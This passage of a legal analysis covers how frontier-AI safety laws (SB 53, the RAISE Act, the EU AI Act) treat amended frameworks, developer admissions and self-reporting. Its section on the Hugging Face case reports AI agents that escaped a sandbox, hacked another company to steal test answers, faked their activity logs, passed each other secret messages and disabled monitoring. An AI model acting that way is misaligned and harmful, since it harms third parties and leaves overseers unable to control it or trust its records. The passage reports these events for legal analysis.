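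The August amendment could still reduce Alder's liability. If a court treated the late test as a continuing violation, the violation would arguably end on 1 August, when the test stopped being overdue. That would lower the penalty if the court calculated it by the day. The one-year limitation period could also start then, rather than on the day Alder ran the test.

However, Alder would have to publish a justification by 31 August. An honest one might read, "We missed the July evaluation and need more time", which is an admission. If Alder instead wrote that it had always tested on schedule but now preferred longer intervals, that would be a false statement about its compliance. SB 53 does not say how detailed the justification must be, so Alder could perhaps write only that longer intervals allow more thorough tests. That would be safer if it were a real reason for the change, although the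 state might call it misleading for omitting the missed test.

### Amended after an admission

If Alder admits the delay in September and amends its framework in October to extend the interval, the July deadline still comes from the old text. The state can use the admission as evidence of the delay, but it doesn't affect which version applied in July.

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests had been late, and it lengthened the testing interval in its safety policy from three months to six to avoid rushing future tests. It did not suggest that the new interval excused the old delay. If the policy had been a frontier AI framework under a law like SB 53, the three-month deadline would still have applied to the late tests, and the six-month interval would have applied to the next ones.

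A developer may say that its amendment only clarifies what the framework always meant. Anthropic described the new interval partly in this way, and OpenAI promised a clarification after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Courts sometimes apply a clarification of a statute to earlier events because it does not change the law, but they decide for themselves whether an amendment is a clarification. In *McClung v. Employment Development Department* (2004), the Legislature had said that an amendment to California's employment discrimination law declared existing law. The California Supreme Court had already interpreted the old text differently, so it treated the amendment as a change and refused to apply it to earlier conduct.

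A court would probably be at least as sceptical of a developer that called its own amendment a clarification. If OpenAI rewrote its clause so that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the new wording would govern later releases, but the court would still have to decide what the February 2026 wording required.

### Amended with a retroactive date

Suppose Alder publishes the nine-month interval in October and states that it has applied "since 1 July". If Alder decided this in October, the stated date should not affect the July deadline. California courts have rejected similar attempts to change private agreements retroactively. In *Cobb v. Ironwood Country Club* (2015), a club whose members had already sued it amended its bylaws to send disputes to arbitration. The appeal court refused to apply the amendment to claims that had arisen before it.

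Backdating could also make Alder's position worse. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework, and a false claim that the nine-month interval was in force in July would be a statement about compliance. Board minutes and the document's editing history would usually show when the company made the decision.

If Alder did adopt the change on 1 July but failed to publish it, the date is true, but Alder has missed the 30-day publication deadline by more than two months. The state could seek a penalty for that. It could also argue that Alder should be held to the six-month interval, because a developer should not benefit from a version it unlawfully kept from the public.

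### Changed but not yet published

An amendment can be lawful before it is published. If Alder adopts the nine-month interval on 1 July and publishes it on 31 July, it meets the publication deadline. But if the test is due on 15 July under the old version, which is still the only one the public can read, it is unclear which version Alder has to follow that day.

The amendment provision favours Alder. Once a developer "makes" a material modification, it has 30 days to publish "the modified" framework. This suggests that the modification exists and binds the developer before publication.

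The state would rely on the main duty to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. All four verbs have the same object, so the framework the developer must follow is arguably the one it has published. That reading fits the Act's purpose of transparency. *Asmus* also required reasonable notice before an employer could end its policy, and nobody outside Alder had notice on 15 July.

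No court has decided the point. Alder's reading fits the amendment provision slightly better, but Alder would need dated evidence that it had completed the change by 15 July. Neither an email proposing a longer interval nor an executive's recollection that everyone had agreed to it would be enough. The state could also examine anything Alder said in the meantime. If Alder told a customer on 20 July that it tested every six months, that statement would be false even if the unpublished version was in force.

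A developer can avoid the problem by making each version take effect only when it is published, as Anthropic does with its voluntary policy. In the EU, the five-day deadline for sending updates to the AI Office makes the dates much harder to dispute.

### Anthropic's revisions in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, so none of its revisions could excuse or create a breach of SB 53. But its detailed public history shows how the same questions would arise for a binding framework. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and then revised it four times in just over three months. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

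| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for AI that automates AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it | Probably makes the threshold harder to reach |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
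| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes when Anthropic must analyse an individual model between reports | Depends on the model |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the research threshold again; narrows access to unredacted risk reports; lets a report stop at a date up to 30 days before publication; requires disclosure of redactions | Mostly looser, but tighter on redactions |

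On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research in Anthropic's safety policy, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had mitigated the risks from a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the structure that tied this requirement to the threshold.

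Version 3.0 described the new threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the overall rate, which is harder to double because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In version 3.4, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

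Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The announcement is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the definition to avoid ever meeting the threshold.

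These revisions also show why a developer's own description of a change doesn't settle whether it is material. On its website, Anthropic wrote that neither of the main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it also called the changes mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". If a company wrote this about a frontier AI framework, the state could use the changelog to argue that the company owed a justification for the change.

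Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a much larger change, moving away from unconditional commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. From version 3.0 onwards, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if one company paused while less careful rivals continued, the world could become less safe. GovAI worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

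**Risk reports.** Version 3.4 took effect five weeks before Anthropic published its August risk report. Previously, all staff with regular security clearance were to receive the unredacted reports. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to give them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It also wrote that the new 30-day allowance would make thorough reports easier to prepare. The August report lists the changes near its start. Because they took effect before publication, the report could have used them even if the policy had been binding.

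Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, dated 14 May 2025, amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders", such as certain employees who might steal a model. Eight days later Anthropic activated that standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. Anthropic said it made the change because the main danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal it.

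The eight days are consistent with both explanations, since a company may change a rule just before it applies either to escape it or because preparing to apply it revealed a problem. Internal records would be better evidence. Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if security staff had concluded months earlier that the standard covered the wrong threats, while Greenblatt's would be more convincing if they first raised the issue after failing a test of protection against insiders.

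Changes to Anthropic's binding document are harder to trace. In December 2025, Anthropic described its *Frontier Compliance Framework* as covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Its page on voluntary commitments adds "harmful manipulation" to the list. Anthropic may have amended the framework, or the December description may have been incomplete. A regulator would need dated copies to know, and SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to keep old versions online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows how a developer could keep such a record. The page preserves the original wording of former safety goals and the dates when Anthropic set and completed or changed them.

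### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new version no longer generally required safety tests on specially fine-tuned versions of its models, which can reveal abilities that don't show in the ordinary version. He had already questioned whether OpenAI was running these tests on its recent models. He also complained that OpenAI had left the change out of its published list of revisions. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a sharper focus on the most severe risks, which may explain the revision in general but not why this change was missing from the list.

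If a large frontier developer dropped a category of safety tests from its frontier AI framework today without mentioning it in the changelog, the omission could violate SB 53. Dropping the tests is probably a material modification, which the Act requires the developer to justify. Justifying only the other changes would probably not satisfy that requirement.

OpenAI's switch to the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 has more immediate legal consequences. If the *Preparedness Framework* was OpenAI's SB 53 framework until then, replacing it was probably a material modification too, and OpenAI had to publish a justification by 27 June. The replacement could not affect the legality of earlier conduct, such as the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But OpenAI can argue that the *Preparedness Framework*'s commitment to halt development no longer bound it under SB 53 by the time of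 the Hugging Face attack in July.

### Does an amendment count as evidence of a violation?

An amendment may look like a concession. If Alder misses a six-month deadline and then extends it to nine months, the state might argue that Alder would not have needed the change unless the old deadline was binding. This argument matters most where the old text was ambiguous, because it adds little when the state can quote a clear deadline.

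California limits this kind of argument. If someone responds to an event by taking a precaution that would have made the event less likely if taken earlier, section 1151 of the Evidence Code bars the other side from using the precaution to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". The usual example is a shop that repairs a broken step after a customer falls. Without the rule, the owner might leave the step broken for fear of seeming to admit fault.

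Applying the rule to a framework raises two difficulties. First, a breach of SB 53 does not require negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after an accident. The California Supreme Court let the injured man use the change as evidence because he was suing under strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The state could make the same argument about SB 53. New York's highest court reached a similar result in *Caprara v. Chrysler* (1981), which also concerned a redesigned car part.

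The other difficulty is that many amendments don't repair anything. Adding an automatic warning when a test is nearly due would be a precaution against another late test, but extending the interval to nine months would only make Alder's promise easier to keep. Excluding evidence of the longer interval would do little to encourage safety.

Developers would cite *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), in which a customer wanted to use an insurer's rewording of an unclear clause to show what the old clause meant. A federal appeals court held that the federal equivalent of section 1151 prohibited this, because companies would otherwise be afraid to clarify their contracts. That reasoning fits safety frameworks well, since the public benefits when a developer clarifies an ambiguous promise. But the decision does not bind California's courts, and the federal rule is broader than section 1151 because it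 also covers defective-product claims that don't require proof of fault.

Under *Ault*, the state can probably use the amendment to help prove that Alder broke its framework. The argument for applying the rule is stronger when the court sets the penalty. If the state argued that adding an automatic warning in October proved that Alder had been careless in July, and so deserved a larger penalty, it would be using a precaution to prove fault. Even then, the state could use the warning for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim by Alder that such a system was impossible.

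The justification published with an amendment may be more useful to the state as evidence than the amendment itself. Federal courts often exclude evidence of a repair but admit the report of the investigation that led to it, and a California court might draw the same distinction. A sentence in the justification such as "our teams could not complete this evaluation in six months" is like that report because it describes what happened before the change.

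EU courts assess evidence freely, so the Commission could rely on both the amendment and the changelog. It would still have to connect them to a breach of Article 55. A signatory that replaced an outdated test with a better one could use the same changelog to show that it was keeping its evaluations up to date.

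## How have regulators used developers' own statements?

California has used OpenAI's statements in a lawsuit over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In its complaint of 16 November 2026, the state treats the company's public assurances about safety as deception, and its admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times as evidence of danger. But the state is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and no regulator has publicly brought a claim under SB 53 for breach of a framework.

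### The attack and the investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

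Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

State officials responded quickly. On 3 August, Iowa's Attorney General announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves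 Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

By then OpenAI had already acknowledged, in a report on 26 August, that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, published an independent report at about the same time. But Mission Local found that OpenAI had limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The two organisations had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated the incident.

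Those questions matter most in a case about a broken framework, so the state had to ask OpenAI directly. OpenAI told investigators about the more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. That is roughly a third of the incidents, unless the two figures count different things.

### How the complaint uses OpenAI's words

California uses OpenAI's statements mainly to show deception. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

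The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits "fraudulent" business practices, which the state can prove by showing that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It need not show that OpenAI intended to deceive them or that anyone relied on the statements. The exact wording of the statements will matter, because the state could use monitoring logs to disprove a claim of constant oversight, but OpenAI could defend a vague phrase like "appropriate safeguards" as an opinion.

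OpenAI might also argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about AI safety because the subject is publicly debated. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a UCL case about press releases and letters in which it defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that these statements could be commercial speech, which has less protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. That reasoning applies fairly well to OpenAI's descriptions of its testing, but not to its predictions about AI in general.

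The state also uses several statements that OpenAI did not present as promises. The table compares them with the assurances. Its final column is an inference from the text of SB 53, not part of the complaint.

| What OpenAI said | How the state uses it | What it would add to an SB 53 case |
|---|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under constant oversight | To show deception | Evidence of a breach only if the framework contained a similar promise |
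| AI-powered cyberattacks were a serious risk, a warning it had given for nearly a decade | To show that the attack was foreseeable | Little, because a breach does not depend on foresight |
| It learned of the attack from Hugging Face | To show gaps in its monitoring | Strong evidence if the framework promised monitoring that should have caught the attack |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times | To show a continuing danger | A starting point, but the state would need dates and the safeguards OpenAI had promised |
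| Its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | To show that its assurances were untrue | Useful if the framework promised monitoring that agents could not disable |

An explanation can hurt the company that gives it. OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which helps it deny that it knowingly let the attack continue. But in saying so, OpenAI also conceded that hundreds of its agents attacked another company for days without its noticing.

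The statement about internal agents comes from a report that OpenAI published in early October. The state also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). During the investigation, OpenAI was therefore still publishing material that the state could use.

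The figure of 80 matters most for the orders the state wants. A court will normally order a company to change a practice only if the practice is likely to continue or recur. One attack might have been an isolated failure, but more than 80 losses of control suggest that there will be more. The state also alleges that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

The same 80 incidents would be much weaker evidence that the developer had departed from its framework. A developer could lose control of an agent without deviating from its framework if the agent escaped from a sandbox that met every requirement. Some of the incidents may also have happened before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

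The state's claim that OpenAI broke its "internal policies" comes closest to alleging a deviation, but it is the state's description rather than an admission by OpenAI. The complaint's introduction does not identify the policies or mention SB 53 or the *Preparedness Framework*. The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office.

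Some evidence supports Pusateri's point about the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, and that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But a common practice can still be unlawful, and the point does not answer the claim of deception. If OpenAI told the public that it had the problem under control, other developers' failure to control it would not make that statement true.

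The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, which OpenAI disputes, and complains that the company answered subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts". The state also relies on OpenAI's publications for some of its own allegations. It can consistently do both because the hearsay exception for admissions applies only when a company's statements are used against it.

Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80 in the remarks Boone reported. OpenAI could still explain it in court, for example by showing that most of the incidents were minor or that its staff stopped them within minutes.

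### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report the attack?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm.

It is less clear whether the attack fell into the category for models that deceive their developer, which excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to find out whether its agents would deceive it and attack a real company.

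In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke. The state would still have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest element to satisfy.

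If the attack did qualify, missing the 15-day reporting deadline would itself be a violation. Snow's statement does not bind the Attorney General or a court. But OpenAI would certainly quote it, and a judge might be reluctant to impose a large penalty for failing to file a report that the responsible office considered unnecessary.

The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is too broad as a description of the whole Act, because a developer's duty to follow its framework does not depend on the reporting threshold.

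Soon after the attack, Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought more work remained. By September he put more emphasis on what California had given up when Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local.

SB 1047 would also have required annual audits by outside firms, which would have given the state evidence that did not depend on what a developer chose to disclose. Without audits, legislators have trouble telling whether the current law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

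In early September Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling on AI companies to agree a safety pact. The legislators described the agents' behaviour as a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### Why might California have chosen older laws?

The introduction to the complaint does not explain the choice, so the reasons below are inferences from what each law requires and allows.

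To prove a violation of SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI departed from a step in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That is difficult if the agents defeated the sandbox that OpenAI had promised. Under the UCL, the state can use any misleading statement to the public, including one in a blog post or in the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*.

To prove a public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. It does not need to show that the company made a promise. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's long record of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks could be similar evidence that it knew of the danger. The harm is harder to compare,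 because lead paint was already in people's houses, while much of the danger from OpenAI's tests comes from attacks that have not happened.

SB 53 provides only for penalties. The state is using its UCL and nuisance claims to ask the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. An order controlling how OpenAI tests new models could cost a company of its size far more than a $1 million penalty.

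The UCL penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each person misled, and 100,000 Californians had seen a misleading assurance, the maximum would total $500 million.

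The state can use the UCL for statements that OpenAI made in 2024 or 2025, before SB 53 existed. Judges have decades of UCL decisions to guide them, while nobody has tested SB 53's penalty section in court. As a general consumer protection statute, the UCL is also less exposed than an AI law to First Amendment challenges and federal preemption.

The state complains that OpenAI has withheld details of the incidents. A claim for breach of a framework depends on those details, such as which monitoring system was running on which day. The state could obtain them during the lawsuit and then ask to add a claim under SB 53. If the one-year limit for penalties applies, the state would normally have until July 2027 to add that claim for the attack on Hugging Face.

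If the last explanation is correct, the state has only postponed an SB 53 claim. If the others are correct, they would apply to future cases too, and California may often prefer the UCL even when a developer has clearly departed from its framework.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also opened inquiries into AI developers in 2026. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and has no special rules for AI. Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

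The agency has used this power for more than 25 years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email reminder service for people taking the antidepressant Prozac and promised to protect their privacy. In 2001 an employee sent a message that showed all 669 subscribers each other's email addresses. The FTC accepted that the disclosure was accidental but alleged that Lilly's promise was deceptive because the company had not trained or supervised its staff well enough to keep it.

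The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers was also accidental. If Anthropic had told customers that the classifiers covered all use of its models, the FTC could make the same argument, but it would have more trouble showing that the gap mattered to customers. A person choosing a chatbot may not care how the company filters its contractors' conversations.

Unlike California, the FTC can act on promises in voluntary policies and on deviations that happened before any state required a framework. However, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Lilly paid nothing, but had to accept an order requiring a security programme. Large penalties come when a company breaks such an order. Facebook settled privacy charges without a fine in 2012, then agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement.

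A first FTC case against a developer that admits a deviation would therefore probably end in an order to keep its safety promises, with heavy penalties if it breaks them again. SB 53 allows a penalty for the first breach, but the maximum is much lower.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Private organisations can also use a developer's disclosures. On 12 November, four days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges violations of the UCL and seeks an injunction.

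The complaint opens with the attack on Hugging Face and then lists other incidents from press reports. The plaintiffs say that in these incidents AI agents got into an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to the trade publication Claims Journal, the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

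Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it does not do so merely to prepare for a lawsuit. The nonprofit plaintiffs will probably have to rely on that decision. Even if they win, they cannot collect civil penalties, which only public prosecutors can seek.

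Private plaintiffs might be able to use SB 53 indirectly, through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers bring a UCL claim based on a federal banking law that they could not enforce directly. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, but the statute does not expressly bar others from using a breach as the basis for a UCL injunction. An admitted deviation could therefore lead to a private lawsuit even if the state decided not to act. A developer would respond that the Legislature intended only the Attorney General to enforce the framework duty. No court has yet ruled on the question.

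### SB 53's enforcement record

As of early December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and there is no publicly known penalty or claim by a regulator under it for breach of a framework. A watchdog group made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and California has not announced any finding on it.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, in separate cases that share lawyers and long identical passages. The cases concern harm from ChatGPT, including to children, and none of the eight states has a law like SB 53. The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached formal proceedings.

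The absence of a case does not show that developers have complied, because the Attorney General does not have to announce an investigation and some of the evidence reaches the state in confidential reports.

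## Do the laws give credit for self-reporting?

None of the three laws guarantees a developer a lower penalty for reporting its own deviation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act tie the amount to the severity of the violation. The EU AI Act's article on fines for providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) doesn't mention self-reporting, although its article on fines for most other companies (Article 99) does. A regulator can still choose to be more lenient with a developer that came forward.

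### Does "severity" in SB 53 include what the developer did afterwards?

SB 53 has no cure period, no safe harbour for deviations that a developer discloses, and no list of mitigating factors. The text that Public.Law publishes bases the penalty, up to a maximum, only on the violation's severity, so a developer that wants credit for an admission has to argue that it makes the violation less severe.

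On a narrow reading, self-reporting can't reduce the penalty under SB 53, because the violation is complete on the day the deadline passes. Announcing a July lapse in September doesn't change how serious it was. Other California laws support this reading because they expressly address the defendant's later conduct, while SB 53 has no similar wording. The state's consumer privacy law directs courts to consider a business's "good faith cooperation" when they set a penalty, and the Unfair Competition Law lets them consider any relevant circumstance that either side raises.

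A broader reading is also plausible, because the severity of a lapse usually depends on its duration and consequences. A developer that discovers a safeguard is off and restores it the next day shortens the violation. If it also warns its customers, they can restrict their own use of the model until the safeguard is back. Both responses make the violation itself less severe, so a court could consider them even if it read the text fairly strictly.

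Disclosure can also be evidence of the developer's state of mind. A court would probably treat a deliberate breach as more severe than an accidental one, and a developer that promptly reports a lapse is less likely to have planned it.

Candour alone is the hardest factor to credit under SB 53. Suppose two developers each finish the same test nine weeks late by accident, and no harm results. The first announces the delay, and an employee reports the second to the Attorney General. The two violations are equally severe. A judge might well order a smaller penalty against the first developer, since SB 53 sets no minimum, but the Act doesn't require one.

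SB 53 encourages some voluntary disclosure but does not offer lower penalties in return. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, the bill encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice and to report critical safety incidents involving models below its computing threshold.

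The same analysis lists the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. One cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but none would reward a developer for reporting itself. This is only weak evidence that legislators rejected the idea, because the analysis doesn't show that anyone proposed it.

Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to issue regulations changing which developers the bill covered. According to a CalMatters hearing transcript, Senator Wiener told colleagues that the Attorney General would "no longer have the authority to issue regulations". The Attorney General could still publish a policy on how his office treats developers that report themselves, but that policy would not bind a court.

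### New York's penalty factors and its new office

The RAISE Act also bases the penalty on severity, so the same arguments apply. But it sets a higher maximum for violations after the first, which could discourage self-reporting. If a developer reports a late test and pays a penalty for it, the maximum for its next violation rises from $1 million to $3 million.

One minor New York provision limits a penalty once the developer corrects its mistake. Under the New York State Senate text, the Department of Financial Services' new office can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for false information in its ownership and contact statement. The charge stops when the developer corrects the statement, no matter who noticed the error. The Act also lets a developer amend an incident report after learning more, but it doesn't excuse a first report that was unlawfully late or incomplete.

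The office could add to these rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking power as broad and notes that California's law grants no similar power. The department's cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies already requires it to consider a company's good faith and cooperation with an investigation when setting a penalty.

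However, the department sets the penalties under its cybersecurity regulation, whereas a court decides the penalty for breach of a framework. The office could create a channel for developers to report deviations and promise leniency on the daily charges it controls. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule requiring a court to reduce a framework penalty, because the only factors the Act gives the court are the severity of the violation and whether it is a first or later one.

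The office is still new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the governor was also considering mandatory safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026). That unit will probably have more influence than the office over how New York treats an admitted deviation.

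### Article 99(7) and Article 101 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two lists of factors for setting fines. Article 99(7) applies to companies such as providers of high-risk AI systems, importers and distributors, while Article 101 applies to a developer fined for breaching Article 55. The table compares Article 99(7), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, with the European Commission's text of Article 101.

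| Factor | Article 99(7) | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, gravity and duration | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the company notified the infringement, and to what extent | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation to remedy the infringement | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Action to mitigate harm to the people affected | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Intention or negligence | Yes | A condition for any fine, not a listed factor |
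| Any other aggravating or mitigating factor | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Commitments to the Commission or under a code of practice | Not mentioned | Yes |

*Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure* (2024), by the law firm CMS, concludes that the Commission could fine a provider under Article 101 in addition to any Article 99 penalty if the provider's general-purpose system is also high-risk. If that provider reported an infringement under each article, the authority applying Article 99 would have to consider the report where appropriate, but Article 101 has no such requirement for the Commission.

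The omission looks deliberate. Articles 99 and 101 are in the same chapter, but legislators included notification as a factor only in Article 99. When they amended parts of that article in July 2026, they could have added notification to Article 101 as well, but they left its factors unchanged.

But the list in Article 101 isn't expressly exhaustive, and the article requires the Commission to take account of proportionality. Competition law suggests that the Commission can consider factors outside the list. The EU's main competition regulation lists only the gravity and duration of an infringement as factors in setting a fine, yet the Commission has run a detailed leniency programme for cartels since 1996.

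The Commission has also rewarded self-reporting outside that programme. In 2018 it fined the clothing company Guess about €40 million for restricting how retailers advertised and sold its products online. It had halved the fine because Guess cooperated beyond its legal duty, notably by revealing an infringement that the Commission didn't know about. The Commission could probably reduce an AI developer's fine under Article 101 for the same reason, but the developer would have no right to a reduction.

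### Credit for commitments under the Code

Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments that a provider offers during a structured dialogue with the AI Office and commitments in codes of practice. The code commitments matter more for a signatory that has deviated from its Safety and Security Framework, but their effect is not obvious.

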